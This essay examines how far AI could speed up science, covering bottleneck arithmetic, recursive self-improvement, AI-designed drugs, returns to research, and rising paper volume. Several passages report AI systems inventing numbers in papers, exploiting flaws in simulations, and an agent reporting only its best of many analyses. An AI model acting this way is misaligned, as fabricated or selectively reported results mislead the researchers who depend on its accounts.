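Imagine a research project that takes one unit of time. A share s of the work cannot go any faster, and AI makes the rest k times faster. The slow part still takes s. The other part used to take 1 − s and now takes (1 − s)/k. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

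speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The share of a project's time that AI doesn't speed up, s, is a bottleneck that limits how much faster the whole project can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors. If s is 0.2 and AI makes the rest of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original time, so it goes only about 4.8 times faster. If s is 0.05, it goes about 17 times faster.

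| Share that stays slow (s) | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a share s of the work stays at its current speed, research as a whole can speed up by at most 1/s, however fast the rest becomes. Achieving a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so s would have to be under 10%. A system that did 95% of the work at 100 times human speed would be enough, but one that did 80% would give at most a fivefold speed-up, even if its part took no time.

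Medicine is the hardest field to speed up. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, five to discover and seven to test in patients and get approved. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over seven years, which is only 1.7 times faster overall. Testing remains slow because patients have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works and whether it does harm, and more intelligence does not make a tumour grow or shrink any sooner.

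Rules and scheduling add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government can change such a rule, unlike the biology of an infection.

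MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in drug development and high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. This fits the results so far: AI has done much better in mathematics than in the laboratory.

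The usual reply is that s can shrink. A researcher who plans well needs fewer experiments, and a good simulation can replace some of the rest. In the example above, cutting s from 20% to 5% raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 17, while making the fast part 1,000 times faster instead of 100 raises it only to 5. So if AI systems have thinking time to spare, they should use it to find ways around the slow steps.

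Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, although no single drug would arrive sooner. Companies could also run more trials at once, but they would need more patients, hospitals and money. The formula doesn't include this gain because it describes the time one project takes.

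Simulation is a less certain solution. Researchers have to check a simulation against real experiments before relying on it, and biologists do not yet understand the human body well enough to predict most side effects. Tomašev and colleagues also warned that AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in simulations. To test a treatment meant to slow ageing, researchers would have to wait decades to see whether people live longer, or find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts longer life. Finding such a sign would also take long studies of real people, though old medical records might help.

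A large speed-up is still possible despite these limits, but its size will differ from field to field. Even with a thousand times as many AI researchers, some parts of medicine could progress only two or three times faster for years.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

AI research seems to have the fewest bottlenecks of any field. Its experiments are computer programs, so researchers don't have to recruit patients or grow cells. It is also the field where faster progress would increase the number and quality of automated researchers.

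Whether this feedback would lead to an explosion depends on λ and β in the idea production function. Here A is the quality of AI software. If doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, then R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement speeds up the next. It is steady if the two are equal, and it slows down if β is larger, because improvements get harder faster than the workforce grows.

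Even the low λ suggested by the experiment on hypotheses would give an accelerating loop if β were about 0.2, the value Bloom and colleagues found for chips. If β were about 3, the value for the whole economy, the loop would slow down. So the argument over explosive progress depends heavily on whether AI software is more like chips or the whole economy, and improvements in software are harder to count than transistors on a chip.

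AI researchers run on computers and also need them to test their ideas. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the computers available for experiments, so the researchers may have to wait. This lowers λ in the formula.

Small experiments use less computing power, but their results can be misleading. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on an online forum, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get bigger. Anyone who compared the two only at small scale would have underestimated the most important improvement of the decade. If other good ideas are like this, AI researchers will need large training runs to find them, even if they plan their experiments very well.

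According to i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path to superintelligence leaves open whether AI self-improvement would accelerate without an obvious limit or follow an S-curve. On an S-curve, progress would rise steeply and then level off when experiments, chip factories or the wider economy could not keep up.

### Evidence from the AI companies

AI companies are now far enough along for some of this to be measured, but people still interpret the evidence in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, says that some observers see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. In a statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaders and senior researchers from the main Western laboratories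 said that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict exactly how much this will speed up progress.

Use of AI agents at OpenAI has clearly grown. In its research department, the median user of the company's coding agent produced 56 times as much text with it in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The ratio of 3.1 agent working days to each human one is also recent; before June, agents put in less time than people.

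OpenAI also offers evidence closer to results. Its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Between January and July, the agents' success rate rose on tasks at several levels of difficulty. The agents became so good at fixing problems with internal research software that one support team stopped holding its help sessions.

It is hard to infer a speed-up from these figures. OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. Under the bottleneck formula, if 20% of the work stays at the same speed and the rest becomes 100 times faster, the slow part grows from 20% of the project's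 time to 96%.

Deciding what to work on seems to be one of the slow parts of AI research. Between January and August, the use of OpenAI's agents grew in every phase of research, but high-level planning stayed a tiny share of their output. That share is measured in words, so it may understate the agents' role in planning, because a good decision can take few words to state.

An episode in August suggests that computing power is scarce too. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing devoted to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and the extra computing used there offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run once chips were available.

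*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering work but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data.

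If speeding up some of the work by 1.6 times makes the whole process only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, the bottleneck formula implies that between 55% and 65% of the process did not speed up at all. Even if engineering took no time, AI progress would then be less than twice as fast. The estimate is one person's judgement, however, and the share that does not speed up will fall if agents learn to choose research directions as well as write code.

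Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, where "end-to-end" means the whole process from idea to finished model. It also found that AI had automated some components of the work but that people remained involved.

In an interview published six weeks later, on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that AI systems already control part of the computing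 used to develop the next Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself and said that people would keep overseeing it, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

The two accounts could both be true. AI could be a major contributor to Google's models without making overall progress much faster, just as a new microscope might contribute to most of a laboratory's papers without doubling their number. The interview was also about the release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. These models made different trade-offs between speed and depth, and releasing several of them quickly is different from making the best model improve faster. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between October and late November.

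The company that made both statements has an interest in how they are read, because a finding of no acceleration is convenient in a safety report and talk of self-improvement attracts investors and customers. The October report is still the better evidence because it addresses the speed of the whole research process.

A faster trend would not prove that the feedback loop is at work either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. At that time, AI agents could do very little research. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Human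 researchers came up with those methods. A company that sees its models improving faster therefore needs to rule out other causes before crediting the feedback loop.

AI researchers could contribute most directly by improving algorithms, but estimates of how fast algorithms are improving disagree. Older work covering 2012 to 2023 found that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put the gain at about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the analysis also appeared, objected that the highest figures depend on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing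 to make up for inefficient methods. Later models would look like a huge advance on those even if the best methods had improved at the usual rate.

AI could speed up its own development more if progress comes mainly from better algorithms rather than bigger computers. Automated researchers can write a better algorithm in a day, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. But rapid algorithmic progress does not show that AI is causing it, since people led most of the research in the years these estimates cover. Laboratories also need computing power to find better algorithms, not only to train the final model, so even a company with unlimited automated researchers would have to choose which ideas to test.

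## What faster discovery would be worth

Supporters of automated science expect it to lengthen lives, raise incomes and protect people from dangers such as pandemics. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal among these benefits, and so does the amount of automation each would need.

### Longer and healthier lives

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the point when AI can do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and telling robots or people how to run them. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the results Amodei expects include treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

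Amodei thinks a few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR, that other scientists use widely. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because talent seems to be what limits them. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once. But Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

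The argument about talent is plausible but not conclusive, because people who make one great discovery also get more money and better laboratories for the next. The step from tools to cures is weaker. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could aim CRISPR at a chosen piece of DNA, but regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR treatment until late 2023.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But those vaccines were unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the disease that a difference between vaccine and placebo soon appeared. Most chronic diseases develop too slowly for a trial to show a difference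 that quickly.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to 3,000. By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates.

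| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Stage in November 2026 | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | Helped to assess 13,000 compounds against a known target | FDA review | Decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | About October 2029 |

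Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is a good drug. It completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill that works in the same way, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But its discoverers used older physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and their head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug".

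Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can add, because AI also chose the protein the drug blocks. Its makers went from finding that target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small, and short for a disease that kills over several years.

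Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's setbacks.

AI-designed drugs have passed Phase 1 trials more often than other drugs, but Phase 2 trials at about the usual rate. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer medicine, reports that 21 of 24 such molecules had passed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. About 40% passed Phase 2, which is close to normal. One explanation, given in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether the biological idea behind it is right. AI seems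 to have become good at making molecules that the body tolerates, but no better at picking what they should act on.

Even the Phase 1 result may overstate AI's advantage. The FDA puts the usual pass rate at about 70%, which leaves a much smaller gap, and with only 24 molecules, some of that gap could be luck. Most AI programmes have also worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes this objection to Bender and colleagues.

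Improving the pass rate in Phase 2 trials would help most. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3, so roughly 6 in 100 get through all three. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90%, about 8 in 100 would get through, compared with almost 13 if it doubled the Phase 2 rate.

David Shaywitz, who wrote a review of the field with Bender, reached the same conclusion from a model of the whole process. Most AI work nevertheless goes into finding molecules, because that is where the data are (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). Chemists already know of more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, compares the new molecules to keys for the wrong locks. She argues that nobody understands human disease well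 enough for AI to work out cures from existing knowledge, so researchers will first have to collect many more measurements of disease.

This record doesn't refute Amodei, because the drugs now in late trials came from older and narrower systems than the ones he has in mind, and a system able to run a whole research programme might choose better targets. But the record does weaken the common claim in AI safety debates that slowing the most advanced AI would delay life-saving medicines, since most of those medicines are still only forecast. According to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase 2.

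New medicines may also reach few people, and Amodei is less confident about their distribution than about the science. Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and many existing treatments still don't reach the poorest countries. He would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the rich world and did little for the rest. He is hopeful because medicines generally do get used once they exist. But faster research alone will not pay for clinics, end corruption or persuade people to accept a treatment they distrust.

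### What research adds to incomes

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a dollar spent on science produces about $70 in social value. By that estimate, if spending $1 billion a year on reforms made $360 billion of science 10% more productive, the gain would be like an extra $36 billion of science, worth about $2.5 trillion. Clancy made up the 10% for illustration.

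Economists often estimate such returns by imagining that research stops for a year. The economy then stays slightly smaller than it would have been, every year from then on, and the country saves one year's research budget. The return on a dollar is the lost income divided by the saving:

return per dollar = g / (r × s)

- g is the growth in output that a year of research produces.
- s is research spending as a share of output.
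- r is the discount rate, the percentage by which income counts for less with each year of waiting.

If research costs 4% of output and raises output by 0.4% a year, and r is 5%, each dollar returns $2. If research instead raises output by 1.9% a year, each dollar returns $9.50. If r is also lowered to 2%, the return is about $24. Counting better health and the gains to other countries would raise it further, possibly to Clancy's $70.

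Research looks like a good investment across this range, but the return depends heavily on how much growth people credit to research. The formula also gives an average over past research, which may not hold if automation multiplies research effort many times over, because later discoveries would probably take more effort, as they have in the past. The past may also be a poor guide if faster science brings dangerous inventions sooner, which is why Clancy questioned whether faster science is good at all.

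The two growth figures come from a dispute about how much research matters to the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, private research accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that growth. Erdil and Barnett add about the same amount for public research, which brings the total for research to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment, and the rest came from things like better management.

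They also point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a machine that can do any job would be worth far more outside the laboratory than in it. They expect ordinary jobs to be automated before research. They judged that only six of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or running long projects, and an AI system that could do all of those could do most other jobs too.

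The estimate of one fifth is probably too low. When a factory buys better robots, the statistics attribute the extra output to investment, even though somebody had to invent the robots. Output per hour also leaves out most of the value of living longer. AI's success in mathematics doesn't contradict the claim that ordinary jobs will be automated first, because mathematics is almost all abstract reasoning, which fits what Erdil and Barnett say about tasks.

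Their argument is about shares, and they accept that fully automated research would by itself probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. Still, a society that mainly wants higher incomes could get much of the gain from AI that does ordinary work, without handing research over to it. The same may be true of part of medicine, because most of the work that makes clinical trials expensive is administrative. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs lie in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which involve negotiating with hundreds of hospitals, enrolling patients and monitoring data.

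### Protection against pandemics and other dangers

Some dangers exist whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Infectious disease caused about a third of deaths in the United States in 1900, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), and a new pandemic could start at any time. Research can reduce such dangers at several points.

Early detection gives people time to act. If infections double every week, an outbreak found four weeks earlier is a sixteenth of the size, and health workers may still be able to trace every case. Vaccines limit the damage once an outbreak has spread, and they help more the sooner they are available. Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Safer technology removes some of the danger in advance. Better ventilation and air filters work against airborne germs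 that nobody has identified yet, and cheap clean energy reduces climate change without requiring people to use less power.

King makes the broadest claim of this kind. He writes that science must become much more productive to deal with climate change, food shortages, drug-resistant infections, cancer and future pandemics, and that AI is "the only feasible way" to achieve that.

Whether "only" is justified depends on how large an increase these problems require, and King gives no figure. Countries can also get more science by spending more, admitting more foreign scientists or choosing projects better. Clancy suggests testing peer reviewers for skill at forecasting which research will succeed. Measures like these could plausibly double the output of science over a few decades, but they could hardly multiply it by ten, because research effort already has to keep growing just to hold progress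 steady. AI is the only way anyone has proposed to get an increase that large. But King's claim is about AI in general, and scientists who use AI as a tool might achieve much of the increase without autonomous AI scientists.

Some of these problems also persist mainly for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease was eradicated only around 1980, after governments paid for a long campaign to find and vaccinate people. Countries could cut carbon emissions a great deal with the solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors they already know how to build. New antibiotics sell badly because doctors rightly keep them in reserve, so companies have little reason to develop them. Research can make action cheaper and so easier to agree on, but somebody still has to decide to act and pay for it.

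Faster discovery could leave governments further behind, because people would have less time to agree on how to use advances such as better vaccines. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Faster science may also create some of the dangers it is supposed to protect against. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy relies on, experienced forecasters expected the risk of a natural pandemic to fall in the coming decades and the risk of an engineered one to rise. Protection therefore depends on which discoveries come first. The ability to develop a vaccine in weeks is worth much more if it arrives before a cheap method of making new viruses.

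### Rivalry between states

Another reason for governments to automate science is that other governments might do it first. On this argument, a country that refuses leaves the benefits and the power to its rivals without stopping the technology. The United States wants its Genesis Mission to "strengthen American leadership in science and technology" and lists national security among the aims, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

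Amodei gives a more developed version, which he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply of chips, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. He sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy, and fears it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective, so he wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives.

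The argument from rivalry is much stronger for weapons, cyber defence and AI itself than for cancer research, because a rival would keep new weapons to itself. A country that does no automated research can still buy a medicine invented abroad or read a published proof, as most countries do today. It would get the medicine later and might pay a high price.

It also assumes that rivals will press on whatever anyone else does. If they are racing partly because they fear falling behind, restraint by one side could slow the other. Suppose that two countries would both prefer going slowly together to racing, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Each would then need a reliable way to check that the other had slowed down, such as monitoring of large data centres. If each would race even when certain that the other had stopped, an agreement would also need penalties.

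Amodei's plan weakens the claim that refusal is pointless. The plan works only if a coalition can deny its rivals the chips they need. Such a coalition could also use its lead to go more slowly, at least until its rivals learned to make enough chips of their own.

Finally, the argument assumes that whoever builds automated researchers will control them. A lead in AI gives a country power only if the systems do what its government intends, and a government that skips safety tests to stay ahead makes that less likely.

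## What automation does to the quality and breadth of science

The benefits of automated science depend on its findings being true and on researchers studying the questions that matter. AI clearly helps scientists write more papers, but it may add much less to knowledge, because papers can be wrong, repeat one another or concentrate on a few popular topics.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

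Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked its results against the judgments of human experts. The model found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

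On average, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use it also lead their first project sooner, after about 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew many batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread from its centre. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six fields, and in more than 70% of the 200-plus sub-fields.

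AI can make individual scientists more productive while narrowing the range of topics that science covers, because it helps most where data are plentiful. Suppose ten scientists each study a different disease, and only two of the diseases have large datasets. If AI triples the output of anyone who works on those two, the other eight scientists have a reason to switch to them. If they all do, the group publishes three times as many papers but studies two diseases instead of ten. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference.

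Some of the extra work probably overlaps. Papers that build on the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that build on the same non-AI paper. Some of the papers that don't cite each other are extremely close in subject, which suggests that researchers did similar work without knowing it. This duplication lowers λ, the return on extra research effort, so tripling the number of papers would not triple progress.

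The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. Since AI papers are under 1% of the total, science as a whole may have lost no breadth. The software may also rate two AI papers as similar partly because both abstracts mention neural networks.

The study is also weak evidence about cause and effect. Scientists who take up AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, which rules out part of this explanation, but they accept that they could not fully establish causation. Their method also misses AI use that authors don't mention. Forces other than AI may also be narrowing research. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found that papers' topics became more concentrated between 2010 and 2025 while research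 teams grew.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI program for predicting protein shapes, has had the opposite effect. It supplied structures for many proteins that had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. They found no similar shift in early drug development.

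Both results fit the explanation about data. AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have data, but it can also draw them towards neglected subjects if it supplies the missing data. This supports the case for self-driving laboratories, which produce new measurements, provided that researchers use them to study neglected questions.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could leave scientists producing more while understanding less, even if it made no factual mistakes. They write that scientists find AI attractive because it seems to offer higher output and a way to remove human bias.

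"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) identifies four roles that scientists have proposed for AI. As a "Surrogate", it stands in for human participants in experiments. As an "Oracle", it summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. As a "Quant", it analyses datasets too large for people to handle, and as an "Arbiter", it judges the quality of research.

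If scientists adopt AI widely in these roles, those who want more output will favour the questions that AI suits best. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture of knowing. AI would also replace people whose different training and experience would have led them to notice different mistakes, creating a monoculture of knowers. In farming, growing a single crop is efficient, but one disease can destroy all of it. Similarly, an error in one widely used AI model could spread through many fields of research.

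Scientists could correct course if they noticed this happening, but three illusions make it hard to notice. The first is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who can get an answer from a machine think they understand the subject themselves. The second is an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists may mistake the questions AI can handle for all the questions worth asking. The third is an illusion of objectivity, in which they may think AI has no point of view, or has every point of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

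The evidence is better for the monocultures than for the illusions. Hao and colleagues' findings are consistent with a monoculture of knowing. Bisht and colleagues' experiment, in which models from rival companies proposed similar hypotheses, supports the idea of a monoculture of knowers. The examples of illusions in Scientific American's interview with Messeri and Crockett, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, come from people using search engines and students using AI assistants, and trained scientists might be harder to fool.

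An AI system may produce a result that nobody can explain. Scientists already rely on things they don't understand, as when a biologist uses a microscope without knowing much optics, but somebody else understands the microscope. Whether or not people should value understanding for its own sake, it has a practical use, because someone who knows why a result holds can tell when it will stop holding. For example, a drug that works in one group of patients may fail in another. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, because they never stop holding.

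Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI. They ask funders and journals to support a variety of methods, and they want universities to be open about who pays for AI and who benefits from it. Crockett adds that funders may need to protect money for research that AI cannot do.

### The flood of papers

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a new limit (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew fastest in the artificial intelligence category, rising more than sixfold in two years, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (Wen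 Le, 2026).

AI speeds up some of the research itself, so part of this growth is real work. But moderators also saw more thin, narrow papers and more "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

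Since 1 October 2026, the server has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while the server develops better rules and tools. In late 2025 the server had already stopped taking review articles and opinion papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one.

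Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have prevented a larger rise, and one month is too short to judge it. But it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It also doesn't stop large numbers of people from each submitting one or two poor papers.

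A large influx of weak papers makes the scientific record less reliable even if reviewers judge each paper as well as before. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 papers, half of them sound, and accept 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. They accept 400 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, so 80% of what they accept is sound. If authors use AI to submit another 1,000 papers, all unsound, reviewers accept 200 of those too, and the share of accepted papers that are sound falls to 57%. In practice, reviewers would also have half as much time for each paper, so they would probably make more mistakes.

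Checking is therefore becoming a bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question these systems raise for policymakers and funders. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth is sceptical of speeding up research before dealing with such obstacles. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, he borrows the comparison to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

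### Invented results and hidden failures

When Beel and colleagues tested the first version of Sakana's AI Scientist, they found wrong and sometimes invented numbers in its papers, as well as coding failures. They compared the system to "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline" (quoted in Sachs 2026, *AI researchers are coming*). The system took about 3.5 hours to do work that would have taken such a student at least 20.

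The second version's success at a workshop means less than it seems because, as Sachs adds, about 70% of all submissions passed the first round. This version also still makes things up.

People who write with AI sometimes publish things it made up. A Columbia University study in The Lancet, summarised by ChatAI, checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. About one paper in 2,828 contained them in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold, though more than 99% of papers still had none. Unchecked AI writing is probably more common than this, because an invented measurement looks just like a real one and can't be looked up the way a reference can.

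The preprint server's penalty for unchecked AI text has the same weakness. Authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of it, according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the AI telling the author to replace sample data with real numbers. An author who deletes the note but keeps the made-up numbers would probably escape the ban. After a ban, the server will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*.

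A paper can also mislead without containing anything false if its author leaves out the analyses that failed. Scientists usually accept a result when chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. A system that tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that does not exist has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one apparent success. People also report results selectively, sometimes without realising it, but an agent can run 20 analyses in an afternoon, and if it reports only the best one, nobody may look at the other 19.

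Journals could use AI to review the extra papers, but AI reviewers may favour AI work, as models favoured their own output in Epoch AI's test. The preference might be weaker in journal review, which is a different task. Still, the test result is a reason to distrust scores that AI systems give to AI papers, including those from Sakana's automated reviewer, which has given increasingly high scores to the company's newer papers.

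### Training and responsibility

Research teams that use AI have fewer junior scientists. Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 on AI papers, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other papers, while the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. Juniors on AI papers are more likely to go on to lead projects and less likely to leave academia, so AI seems to reduce the number of places for juniors but help those who get one. The figures don't prove that AI displaced anyone, though, since projects that suit AI may have needed fewer people anyway.

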